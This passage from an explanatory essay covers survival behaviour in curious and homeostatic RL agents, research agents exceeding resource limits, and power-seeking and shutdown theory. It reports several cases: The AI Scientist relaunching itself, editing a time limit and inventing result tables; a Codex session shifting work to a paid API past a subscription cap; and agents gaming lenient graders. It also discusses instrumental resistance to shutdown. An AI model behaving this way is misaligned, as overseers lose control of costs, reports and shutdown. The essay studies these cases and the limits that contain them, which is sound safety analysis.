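Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that their framework, in which agents value the entropy of their future actions, "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct." Death is an absorbing state where the only action ever available is to do nothing. The entropy of a single option is ln 1 = 0, so death has a value of zero. A living agent that could always choose freely among nine actions would have a value of ln 9/(1 − γ) ≈ 220 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

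The same arithmetic explains why such an agent sometimes acts predictably. Suppose it will starve in 10 steps unless it walks straight to food. If it wanders at random, it earns a reward of about 21 before it dies and nothing afterwards. If it walks straight to the food, it earns nothing for 10 steps, but the freedom that follows is worth about 199.

Researchers tested a variety-seeking agent in a grid of four rooms with food in a corner of each. The agent lost one unit of energy per step, could store up to 100, and died at zero. Episodes lasted up to 50,000 steps. A second agent received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, plus a far smaller reward for food. It acted at random 45 percent of the time, a rate chosen so that both agents lived equally long. The second agent spent most of its time beside one food source, while the variety-seeking agent visited all four rooms, and every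 square unless the food gave little energy. When the variety-seeking agent's energy ran low, it headed for food with almost no variation in its actions. An agent that always moved at random died before it had seen much of the grid.

In another grid, the agent was a mouse chased by a cat, and it could hide in a home the cat could not enter. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle to reach the only food source. The variety-seeking mouse ran clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, while an agent rewarded for staying alive ran clockwise up to 90 percent of the time. The researchers again matched the two agents' lifetimes, so the drive changed only the mouse's way of surviving.

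In these grids, the researchers computed the best policy from the exact rules of the environment, so the agents did not have to learn by trial and error what killed them. A simulated four-legged robot learned from experience to stay upright and walk around, although the researchers had specified only that falling or raising its torso above a set height led to an absorbing state.

### What happens without the advantage of being alive

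The entropy of an agent's actions equals the logarithm of the number of available actions minus a penalty for acting predictably. An agent that is rewarded for entropy and has nine actions therefore receives a bonus of 2.20 for each step it stays alive, less the penalty. This bonus is another form of survival bias because it makes the agent stay alive, in addition to the varied behavior that the penalty produces.

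Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues removed the bonus for having more available actions by subtracting the logarithm of their number in each state from the reward. Choosing evenly among nine actions then earns 2.20 − 2.20 = 0, the same as doing nothing forever after death. The best policy is to act at random everywhere, and an agent following it in the four rooms died very quickly.

Rewarding unpredictable results can also undermine survival. In another experiment, the agent balanced a pole on a cart, and its pushes sometimes failed on the right half of the track. Agents with a higher β spent more time on that half, which considerably shortened their lives at some settings.

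In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) objects that the survival instinct depends on an unrealistic model of death. A real body breaks down after death and mixes with its surroundings, which increases disorder. Kiefer concludes that death "ought to be attractive" to these agents unless they start with a distinction between themselves and their environment.

The objection depends on β. Suppose that a dead agent's remains shift at random among 100 equally likely arrangements at every step, which gives them an entropy of ln 100, or 4.61, per step. In an otherwise predictable world, a living agent with nine actions receives a reward of at most 2.20 per step, so dying yields more if β is above about 0.48. With β = 0, the disorder adds no reward, because a dead agent has no actions to vary. But in that case the designer has already decided which changes in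 the world count as the agent's actions, and Kiefer argues that this division is what makes the agent protect itself.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested two older objectives, empowerment and one from the free energy principle. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions control what happens to it. In the four rooms, the empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and on the cart it kept the pole near upright. Under the free energy objective, an agent keeps itself close to a set of desired states. The researchers proved that if the world is deterministic and the agent desires all living states equally, this objective is the same as a reward of 1 for being alive and 0 for being dead.

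### Agents that seek the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues, in *SMiRL*, gave agents roughly the opposite of a curiosity reward. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning." At each step, the agent fits a simple statistical model to the states it has seen so far in the episode, and its reward is the log probability of the next state under that model:

r = log p(next state)

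The model starts over in every episode. The policy receives the model's current parameters and the time step as inputs, so it can learn that staying in an unfamiliar place makes that place familiar. An agent may therefore accept surprise now to avoid more of it later. In the HauntedHouse test, enemies chased the agent, and the doors to a safe room moved between episodes. The agent learned to search for the doors even though the search was surprising.

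The clearest results come from a small version of *Tetris*, in which pieces of three squares fall onto a board 4 squares wide and 10 high. The model records how often each square has been filled. A square that has been filled in 10 percent of past frames adds ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward when it is empty and ln 0.1 = −2.30 when it is filled.

Careless play scores poorly on this measure. If the stack keeps rising to the top and collapsing, so that each of the 40 squares is filled half the time, each square contributes ln 0.5 and the reward is −27.7 per step. If the agent clears rows so that only the bottom two ever change and the rest stay empty, the reward is −5.5.

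After 2,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and did not die in its 100-step episodes. It did as well as an agent trained on the game's own reward. Agents trained on RND or the 2017 curiosity module got worse over time, because they made a growing number of different block patterns instead of clearing the blocks. Berseth and colleagues ran each method five times.

The results were similar in a Doom scenario, where the surprise-minimizing agent learned to dodge fireballs while the curious agents took more damage as training went on. In another test, a simulated humanoid started at the edge of a cliff, moving forward at 1 meter per second. The surprise-minimizing agent learned to brace itself against the ground, and the curious agents learned to jump off.

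The same kinds of curiosity reward went with longer games in *Breakout* and *Mario*. The difference arises partly because an agent sees unusual patterns in *Breakout* by keeping the ball in play, but in *Tetris* by playing badly. A reset also loses the agent less reward in *Tetris*. About 13 pieces fill the board, so a curious agent is never more than about 13 steps from where it died. With the corridor's rewards and γ = 0.99, walking back 13 steps loses about 11 in discounted reward, compared with 57 for 100 steps.

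The humanoid had trouble learning to walk on a treadmill that carried it backward when it was trained only to minimize surprise. Adding a curiosity reward improved its gait and kept it on the treadmill longer, probably because the combined reward encouraged it both to explore and to avoid falling.

### Why the familiar agent does not choose to die

In the *Tetris* experiment, the board empties when the blocks reach the top, but the episode continues and the model keeps its record. The reward is never positive, so if the end of the game counted as zero, the agent would do better by losing at once. This termination bias also appears in imitation learning.

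Death resets the game to an empty board. Because an empty board is familiar, a curious agent loses reward by returning to it, but a surprise-minimizing agent with a tall, unusual stack may gain reward. The surprise-minimizing agent survives because it avoids the rising stack that leads to death. The experiments did not vary what happens after a death, so this explanation is based on the reward formula.

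An agent driven to avoid surprise also learns no skills if nothing disturbs it. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent could avoid surprise by doing nothing, and they chose environments with falling blocks, enemies or moving ground.

### Agents that keep themselves in range

Homeostatic agents receive reward for keeping internal variables such as energy or temperature near a target, so survival is close to their stated objective. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews the standard version, in which the reward at each step is the reduction in the agent's distance from the target. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) gave a simulated four-legged animal two nutrients with a target of 0 each. The animal died if either left the range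 from −1 to 1. Its reward was 100 times the reduction in squared distance, minus small penalties for posture and effort. With one nutrient at −0.9 and the other at 0, the animal gains 81 by returning to the target and loses 19 by starving, before those penalties. In the basic version, each nutrient fell by 0.00015 per step, so an animal had to eat about 80 balls of each kind of food to last a full episode of 60,000 steps. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) made survival itself the objective. Its reward is the log of the probability of surviving the next step, and these logs add up to the log of the probability of surviving all the steps.

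Homeostatic agents can learn caution without dying, because they lose reward whenever they move away from their target internal state. In a simulation in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, an untrained agent raised or lowered an internal variable at random. The chance that it chose the same direction ten times in a row was about 1 in 1,000, so it learned that moving away from the target was bad long before it reached a deadly extreme. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) suggest that curiosity could emerge in agents that learn to maintain themselves, but they do not test this hypothesis experimentally.

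### How the drives compare

| Drive | What death does to the reward | Does survival follow? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, without an end-of-episode signal | Sends the agent back to familiar states that earn little | In some games, but not in *Tetris* or on the cliff | A dull frontier, a short way back, or a surprising death |
| Variety (maximum occupancy) | Leaves one action, which earns zero forever | Yes, in the environments tested | Subtracting the log of the number of actions, or a disorderly death with a high enough β |
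| Familiarity (SMiRL) | Usually follows or brings unfamiliar states | Yes, where the world is unstable | A calm death, or an end that counts as zero when rewards are negative |
| Homeostasis | Comes after a costly move away from the target | Usually, since the target lies in the safe range | A vital variable missing from the reward, or a target outside the safe range |

Agents with opposite drives can both avoid death because each compares it with the alternatives. An agent that seeks variety finds death too monotonous, while one that seeks the familiar finds the events around death too irregular. Neither needs a separate reward for being alive, but both depend on how the designer chose to model death.

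An experiment could test this by changing only what the agent sees after it dies. One version of a game would show a black screen forever, and the other would show random static forever. In both, the agent could no longer act, but the algorithm would keep counting rewards. The black screen should attract a surprise-minimizing agent, because each black frame makes the next one more familiar, until the reward reaches its maximum of zero. The static should attract an agent rewarded for prediction errors, because it can never predict the next frame. A variety-seeking agent with β = 0 should avoid both equally, and one with a high enough β should choose the static.

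## Research agents that extended their time or used extra resources

Curious game agents learned to prolong play because training rewarded them for what happened during it. Some research agents built on language models have also used more time or computing power than their developers meant to give them, but the explanation must be different because these systems do not reward the model for each further step. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. A program called the harness turns it into an agent by sending it instructions, running the code it writes, returning the results and enforcing any limits.

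The best-known case is The AI Scientist, a system that produces machine-learning papers from start to finish. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released it in August 2024 with researchers from the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia.

### How The AI Scientist works

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, start the system from a template, a small script that trains a model within a few minutes. They add one or two sample ideas, and the system then works through a loop:

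1. The harness asks the language model for a new research idea and shows it the ideas it already has. The model scores each idea for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.
2. The model searches a database of published papers, and the system discards ideas that are too close to existing work.
3. Aider, a coding assistant that also runs on a language model, edits the experiment script, and the harness runs it. If the run fails or takes too long, Aider receives the error and can try again up to four times. Each idea gets up to five experiments.
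4. Aider writes a paper from its notes and plots.
5. A language model reviews the paper by the guidelines of a machine-learning conference.

Novelty enters this loop as an instruction in the first step and a filter in the second, not as a reward. Lu and colleagues used four existing models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o, and did not train any of them for the project. A high novelty score keeps an idea on the list but does not change the model's weights. No reward accumulates over time either, so the model has no return that a longer run could increase.

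The filter was also lenient. It passed 515 of 616 ideas across three research topics and four models, and each model judged the novelty of its own ideas.

### What the developers saw

Lu and colleagues ran the model's code with little to separate it from the rest of the machine, and they report several unexpected results.

In one run, the system added a command to the experiment script that made the script start another copy of itself. Each copy did the same, so the number of running processes kept growing until someone stopped them by hand.

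In another run, the system changed the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model being trained, after every training update. The checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte. Even checkpoints of only 200 megabytes would take up a terabyte after 5,000 updates.

In some cases, when an experiment ran past its time limit, the system tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiment faster, which it could have done by training a smaller model or testing fewer settings, for example. Most experiments did not need more time. A batch of about 50 ideas took roughly 12 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs), or about two GPU-hours per idea, including the writing.

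Sakana AI listed the relaunch and the edited time limit as "bloopers" in its announcement and wrote that the system occasionally tries to increase its chance of success in this way. The evaluation covered 616 ideas, of which 317 got through their experiments, but neither the announcement nor the paper gives a count of relaunches or edited time limits.

The agent's freedom to edit the script sometimes helped. The developers had forgotten to create an output folder in one template, and in every successful run on that template the agent noticed the error and fixed it. But the same freedom lets an agent remove a time limit from the script, unless something outside the script prevents it.

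### The dispute over the time limit and the relaunch

Lu and colleagues wrote that the system bypassed constraints set by the experimenter, and Sakana AI described it as modifying its own execution script. Some commentators took the incidents as a real-world example of an AI trying to gain resources and copy itself. A critic who compared the company's screenshots with the released code objected to all of these descriptions.

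The objection depends on the difference between the experiment script, which Aider is instructed to edit, and the harness, which launches the script and waits for it to finish. In the released version, the time limit is in the harness, where the agent cannot change it. The screenshot shows an edit to the experiment script, involving a timer like the one in the released templates. The critic concluded that an earlier version probably had a time limit inside the script. If so, the agent edited a file it was told to edit.

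The critic also looked for a rule against changing the limit, but the released prompts do not mention the limit. They also do not distinguish the parts of the setup that belong to the experiment from those that belong to the system running it.

The relaunch has a similar explanation. In the prompt, the developers told the model that after each change "we will run" a command that starts the experiment script, and added in capital letters that the proposed change must use this command format. They meant that the harness would run the command and that the edited script had to remain compatible with it, but a model could easily read this as an instruction to put the command into the script. The model's comment on the edit fits that reading, since it wrote that the change would automatically start the next experiment when the current one finished.

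The critic considered the checkpoints wasteful. Extra storage would count as a resource in the relevant sense if it helped the system write its paper, but thousands of nearly identical copies of a small model do not help with that.

This account is also uncertain, because the screenshots match none of the released logs and the critic had to infer the prompts and code in use at the time from a later version. The location of the time limit is unclear too. The model wrote in a comment that the run timed out after 7,200 seconds, and the developers later gave 7,200 seconds as the limit for each experiment, without saying that the limit was in the script. The harness may therefore have stopped the run, even though the model edited the script.

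The edit's effect depends on whether the script's limit was the only one. Suppose the model raised that limit from 7,200 to 14,400 seconds. The next run could last twice as long, unless the harness also stopped every run at 7,200 seconds, in which case the edit would change nothing. Lu and colleagues write that the system attempted to extend the limit, which is consistent with either case.

The critic was answering a commenter who had also found the incidents less alarming than they first sounded. That commenter compared the model to a junior engineer who misunderstands what a failing test is for and raises its time limit to make it pass. The commenter was still concerned by the behavior, because the reason an agent crosses a human-set limit matters less than that it crosses it. An agent that treats a limit only as an obstacle to finishing its task will remove it, just as an agent that understands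 the limit and ignores it would.

The commenter is right about the practical risk, since the developers did not want longer runs and the agent tried to get them. But the incident is not evidence that the agent would override a limit it had been told to respect. To test that, researchers would have to run the same experiments with different instructions. One group of agents would get the original prompt, a second would also be told that the time limit is fixed, and a third would be told how to ask for more time. If the second group did not make the edits, the missing instruction would explain why the first group did. If the second group still made them, the critic's explanation would be wrong.

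Another failure in the same paper suggests that instructions affected the system's behavior. An early prompt told the system always to include ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method at a time. When the system lacked the computing budget for them, it sometimes invented a whole table of results instead of trying to get more computing power. Lu and colleagues solved this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed.

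### What the journal version says

In March 2026, *Nature* published a later account of the system, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It describes a paper written by the system that scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. The researchers withdrew the paper after review, as they had planned from the beginning. The article's main text and methods section do not mention the relaunch, the checkpoints or the edited time limit, so they neither confirm nor correct the 2024 account of these incidents. The main text does call for more research on keeping open-ended exploratory AI safe.

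The article describes a limit of 7,200 seconds per experiment and up to four repair attempts for the version that starts from a template. A newer version writes its own code from scratch and explores many variants of an experiment in parallel, each for at most one hour. Two of its four stages, the main experiments and the ablation studies, end when the computing budget runs out. If a variant's code produces an error, the system records the error, marks the variant as faulty and ends that attempt, though it can return to the variant later.

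The developers also found that papers scored higher with an automated reviewer when the system could try more variants. More computing power therefore helps the system with its task, so an agent that controlled its own budget would have a reason to increase it.

### What keeps a language-model agent running

A game agent acts at every step because the training software requires an action each time. Similarly, a language model stops after each reply, and the agent's harness determines whether to call it again.

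The chip company Cerebras wanted a coding agent to do research without supervision. According to Cerebras' *how to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating*, OpenAI's Codex ran once and exited, so the team built a loop to restart it each time. They then compared two models as the researcher, with the task of improving the training of a small language model. The agent kept working in this experiment because the loop restarted it.

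The experiment followed autoresearch, a method by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that *vibe research* (2026) describes. An agent edits one training script, runs an experiment of exactly five minutes, and keeps the change only if the trained model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. The fixed time saves money, and it also stops the agent from seeming to make progress just by extending its experiments, since training for longer usually improves the result even without a good idea. Agents have the same incentive to extend experiments in any research system that judges experiments by their results and lets the agent choose how long they run.

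A long run counts as an overrun only if the developers did not plan it. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designed psychology studies, collected data from 288 people online and wrote up the results. A project took 17 hours of processing on average and cost about $114, not counting payments to participants. Some coding sessions lasted more than eight hours. Each coordinating agent repeated a cycle of proposing, checking and revising until its work passed the checks or it reached a preset number of cycles.

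### Coding agents that used more than their owners planned

Most later reports of overruns come from people who use coding agents for everyday work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that over 10 percent of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. With so much use, even rare faults will produce some dramatic stories, and people are more likely to post about an unexpected bill than about an ordinary day, so these reports can show that overruns happen but not how often.

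The clearest case of an agent working around a limit is from July 2026. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum describes splitting a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions on a subscription with a usage limit. When one session reached the limit, it wrote scripts that sent the work to OpenAI's API, which charges for each request. The API key it needed was in a settings file in its working folder, so it did not have to break into anything.

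The user's billing records show 1,917 requests on July 19, which cost about $453. The account recharged automatically from the user's card three times. The July bill was $812.47, despite the $600 spending limit the user had set for the organization. Without the July 19 requests, it would have been about $360.

Neither of the two limits on this job worked as the user expected. The subscription limit covered only work done through the subscription, and the agent had found another way to pay. Spending continued after the bill reached the $600 limit. Both limits were account settings, which is different from telling the agent to stop when the subscription ran out. The billing records are good evidence of the cost and the number of requests, but they cannot show why the agent chose this route. The other details come from the user's own report. The scripts did prolong the job, which the user had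 asked the agent to finish.

In other cases, the extra use came mainly from the harness. By September 2026, Codex had a goal mode, which keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* explains what happens when the agent has to wait, for example for a long computation. The harness restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn and demands evidence that it is still waiting, so the model has to keep checking. Only one of the available models has a tool for pausing. At every check, the model rereads its whole working record, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which providers measure use.)

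If the agent rereads a 300,000-token record each time it checks whether the computation is still running, checking once a minute means reading 18 million tokens an hour.

Relux Works, a software company, reviewed 3,808 of its own sessions and found that the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens. On average, each of them used as many input tokens as 72 ordinary sessions. Some of that difference arises because people use goal mode for their longest jobs. The company's explanation is still more convincing than one based on the agent's persistence, because the harness restarted the model.

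Subagents, which an agent starts to share its work, can use up a budget even faster. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) cites a public bug report on Codex with 632 entries for running sessions within one second and 248 sessions created over two days. The weekly token budget ran out 20 to 50 times as fast as it would have with a single agent. At that rate, a budget that would last one agent a week would be gone in three to eight hours.

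The 632 entries in one second outnumber all the sessions created in two days, so they are probably log entries, several of which can belong to one session, rather than separate agents. The evidence is also second-hand, from a report of a software fault, and does not establish whether the model decided to start so many sessions or the program did so by mistake. Codex has since gained a token budget shared by all of an agent's threads. Ten subagents with separate budgets of a million tokens could use ten million in total, which a shared budget of one million prevents.

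Agents that work as designed can also use large numbers of tokens. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by a developer who writes as rulestack, describes a single prompt that kept Anthropic's coding agent busy for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived helper agents used 2.34 billion of the tokens, or about 106 million each. The account is first-hand and gives an exact total, but showing that an agent exceeded a limit would also require knowing what limit the owner had set and whether the agent had access to that information.

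To an observer who sees only the token count, a software fault can look like an agent refusing to stop. *GPT-5.6*, an OpenAI forum post titled after the model in use, describes a Codex session on July 29 that used up the user's whole allowance and produced nothing. The title gives 25,000 calls and 76 restarts. The user had run much larger jobs earlier that month without trouble. After reading the local logs, the user concluded that the program was stuck in a loop of restarts and compaction (shortening the agent's working record when it gets too long). If that is right, the agent did not decide to use the allowance.

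### Limits the agent cannot edit

After the 2024 incidents, Lu and colleagues recommended running such systems in isolation, with limits on storage and internet access. Two research systems from 2026 put their limits where the agent's code cannot reach them.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that looks for better solutions to problems whose answers a program can check, such as designing quantum circuits. Ganesan divided the system into a "genome," which contains the agent's prompts, tools and notes, and a "kernel," which contains the scoring programs, the archive of results and the budget. The agent can rewrite the genome but not the kernel.

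Each research run takes place in a fresh, isolated environment and lasts up to about an hour. By default, it can spend $4 on model use. The kernel checks the budget before every model call and ends the run when the money runs out. The agent cannot change this by editing its own files, because the check happens before the model produces anything.

A check of this kind can still let an agent exceed the cap by up to the cost of one call. If the check compares only the money already spent with the cap, an agent that has spent $3.90 can make one more call, and if that call costs 30 cents, the total is $4.20.

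The cap applies to each run, not to a whole project. In three tests, the system worked without human help to choose its own problem, write a program to check the answers, search for a solution and report the result. Each test cost between $7.59 and $9.97 because it consisted of several runs. The total stays under control only because the kernel also sets the number of runs. An agent that could start new runs itself, as The AI Scientist's script did, could get around a per-run cap.

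Ganesan also limits the cost of self-improvement. The kernel accepts a change to the genome only if the new version costs at most 1.5 times as much as the current one. Because this limit is relative, the allowed cost could grow with each accepted change. Four changes that each used the full allowance would multiply the cost by about five, although the cap on each run would still apply. This growth has not happened. The system's one attempt to adopt working notes it had written for itself failed because it cost too much.

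The agents did exploit weaknesses in parts of the setup that they could read or influence. Four times, they got high scores from lenient scoring programs without properly solving the problem, usually within one round. Under Ganesan's rule, an agent may change anything it has a legitimate reason to change, except what would let it alter its own grade. The same rule applies to money, since an agent that can spend more can usually score higher.

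The second system, *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), also writes papers from an initial idea. It runs every experiment in a container, an isolated environment that the operating system can stop from outside. Each container gets 8 gigabytes of memory and, by default, 300 to 600 seconds to run. Before an experiment starts, the system scans the code for forbidden commands, including several that launch other programs. It blocks serious violations and only logs others.

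Like The AI Scientist, AutoResearchClaw sends a failed experiment back to an agent for repair. The AI Scientist edited its time limit at this step. The same edit would have no effect in AutoResearchClaw, because the container's clock keeps running whatever the script contains.

| What The AI Scientist's code did | Control in AutoResearchClaw | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Started copies of itself | Scan for commands that launch programs | Blocked, if the command is on the list |
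| Raised its time limit | Clock on the container | The run ends at the original time |
| Saved nearly a terabyte of checkpoints | No storage limit listed | Only the short running time restricts it |
| Imported unfamiliar software libraries | List of permitted libraries | Blocked or logged |

The storage row shows a gap, because a program that writes one gigabyte per second could fill 600 gigabytes in ten minutes. The scan is also weak because it recognizes only the commands its developers thought of. A limit on the number of processes in a container would stop a script from multiplying, no matter how it started the copies.

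Both systems also reduce what an agent loses when its run ends early. Ganesan's agents must keep their best solution saved, because the spending cap can end a run at any turn and the kernel scores whatever is saved. Liu and colleagues tell their agents to test every condition once before repeating any, so that an interrupted experiment still gives a usable comparison. An agent that has already saved its work gains less from a few extra minutes than one that would lose everything if stopped.

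An outside limit covers only the resource it measures. The subscription limit in July 2026 restricted use of the subscription, but the agent moved its work to a different account. AutoResearchClaw would probably have prevented this. It turns off network access while an experiment runs, so a script could not have reached a paid service even with a valid key.

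## Whether these cases show a drive for self-preservation

An agent can have a reason to stay in operation even if its goal has nothing to do with survival, because staying in operation can help it achieve that goal. Researchers call staying in operation for this reason instrumental self-preservation. Curious game agents that avoid dying look like an early example, and some researchers cite them as one. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) writes that the idea of advanced AI resisting shutdown "already finds some experimental support" and cites the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues as the example.

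### Why almost any goal might favor survival

The best-known version of the argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial intelligence. A "drive" here is a tendency that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers counteract it, and it does not require an instinct or a feeling. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of the conference talk, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen is bad when judged by that goal. The same reasoning applies to a robot that makes coffee or cures diseases.

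The argument has three premises:

- The agent chooses its actions for their effect on a goal.
- Shutdown permanently ends its progress toward that goal.
- The agent can foresee that an action would lead to shutdown.

The curious game agents give the argument some support, because they learned to survive even though their reward formula has no term for life or death. They did so in more than one game, and in the 2018 study they did so even after Burda and colleagues had removed the end-of-episode signal, which would have been the obvious explanation. The agents also had no language and no description of what death is. If such simple agents can learn to survive from a reward for surprise, it would be unwise to assume that more capable agents with other goals will not.

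### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by counting how many goals make it best to stay alive. They cite the curious Atari agents as an example, since avoiding death helps an agent both finish the game and satisfy its curiosity.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, illustrates the counting with a simplified *Pac-Man*, a game in which the player runs through a maze eating items and avoiding ghosts. In this version, either a nearby ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways, each representing a different goal. Death has the highest value in two of them, so the other four favor survival. If a surviving player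 could reach 99 different endings, only one goal in a hundred would favor immediate death.

The theorem takes any reward function and considers every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. For any single state in which an agent could stay forever, at least half of these shuffled versions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. This is what "most reward functions" means in the paper, and it is not an estimate of how many of the goals that real designers choose would have this effect.

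Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the return of the best policy, R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change, and E is the average over reward functions. The factor in front converts a long sum into a reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose among three has a power of 3/4. An agent that dies loses this choice, so staying alive counts as seeking power.

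The result about shutdown holds under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- Each state has a fixed reward.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The agent maximizes its average reward per step, which is the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.
- Shutdown is an absorbing state, and the agent could settle in other places instead.

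In their *Pac-Man* example, Turner and colleagues meet the last condition by assuming that death leads to a permanent game-over screen.

### Objections and later caveats

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies the point to survival. If an agent also values human wishes, staying on may help with one of its goals but conflict with another. This matters for language models, which learn from many kinds of text and feedback, but it hardly applies to a purely curiosity-driven agent, which has only one reward.

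Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The theorem counts places to stay, so it implies that most goals favor entering a big enough Dreamland. If there are three places outside and nine inside, and each is equally likely to be the best, nine goals in twelve favor going in. If most agents really would go to Dreamland, designers would have an easy way to neutralize them. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent might notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and treat them as one, in which case counting states is a poor guide to whether an agent will avoid shutdown.

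Shuffled rewards are also a poor guide to any particular agent. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most shuffled versions of its values would lead it to do something else. Thorstad compares this to a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would favor robbery, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have had the swapped values. Turner and colleagues partly accept this, writing that some shuffled versions may be more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise describes such results as tendencies across possible goals rather than facts about a fixed agent. Researchers know the curious agents' reward and can work out how much of it an agent loses by dying, so they don't need to average over other possible goals.

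Turner and colleagues also warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the theorem, calling the account "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's network during training, but the trained agent does not come to value reward for its own sake. On this view, "the agent avoids death to keep its curiosity reward" is shorthand for saying that training strengthened the moves that were followed by more reward than expected, and the network now makes those moves.

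Later work by Turner and Tadepalli dropped some of the theorem's conditions. It does not require an optimal policy, only a "retargetable" training process, meaning one that designers can redirect from one outcome to another by changing the reward or some other setting. An algorithm that never gets out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* is not retargetable, because no reward outside that room can affect what it learns. Algorithms that explore well are retargetable, so Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to produce agents that seek power more often. The framework does not fit purely curious agents well, because their designers assign no values to outcomes and so have none to swap.

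Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that has learned one of the many goals consistent with its training rewards and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. Their result assumes that the agent has a goal and applies it to new situations, which is the point in dispute for the game agents.

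### Where the game agents depart from the argument

A curious *Mario* agent keeps playing after it dies, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which plays no more chess after someone turns it off. The agent's loss from a reset has an upper limit, while the loss from a permanent end keeps growing as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

The theory of power contains the same difference. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can go back and forth between two states in one step, the power of the two states differs by at most

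(c − b)(1 − γ)

where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. The way back from a game over takes longer than one step. If it reliably takes k steps, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 1 − γᵏ. For a walk of 100 steps, that is 0.63 with γ = 0.99, 0.10 with γ = 0.999 and 0.01 with γ = 0.9999. The limit goes to zero as γ approaches 1, which is the case that the shutdown result covers. An agent that met the theorem's other conditions would therefore have no reason to avoid a game over from which it could always recover.

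If the training software sends the end-of-episode signal, no reward after death counts toward the agent's return. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that a game agent will probably avoid ending an open-ended game because it can't affect its reward afterwards. But this is survival bias, which depends on zero being the lowest reward a curious agent can get. In the theorem, shutdown can have any reward, and survival is favored only because there are more ways to survive than to shut down.

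The game agents also do not need foresight to avoid death, because they learned to avoid it by dying many times. Even when they have a forward model, the policy does not use it to choose buttons. An agent can therefore learn to jump at the edge of a pit without anticipating a fall. This may carry over to pits that look similar, but the *Mario* agent that Pathak and colleagues moved to a level with a dark background made almost no progress. An off switch would be a much less familiar danger. At first, a curious agent would probably be drawn to it, because its effect would be hard to predict.

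Whether the agent would stay cautious once novelty was gone depends on whether it is still learning. A trained policy does not need reward to act, so if researchers stop updating the network, the agent will keep dodging enemies even when nothing is new to it. If training continues without any reward, the skill may decay, as the *Mario* agent's progress did on the third level. Curiosity also does not favor survival in every environment, as the *Tetris* and cliff experiments showed.

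This does not refute instrumental self-preservation. An agent that values survival only as a means should give it up when it stops being useful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way survival could instead become an end in itself. If designers want an agent to shut down, but the agent confuses progress toward shutdown with reward, it may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting reward for steps toward shutting down. The game results give no reason to think that curious agents treat survival as an end.

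### Emergence, representation and resistance

People who discuss these cases often run together three claims, which need different evidence.
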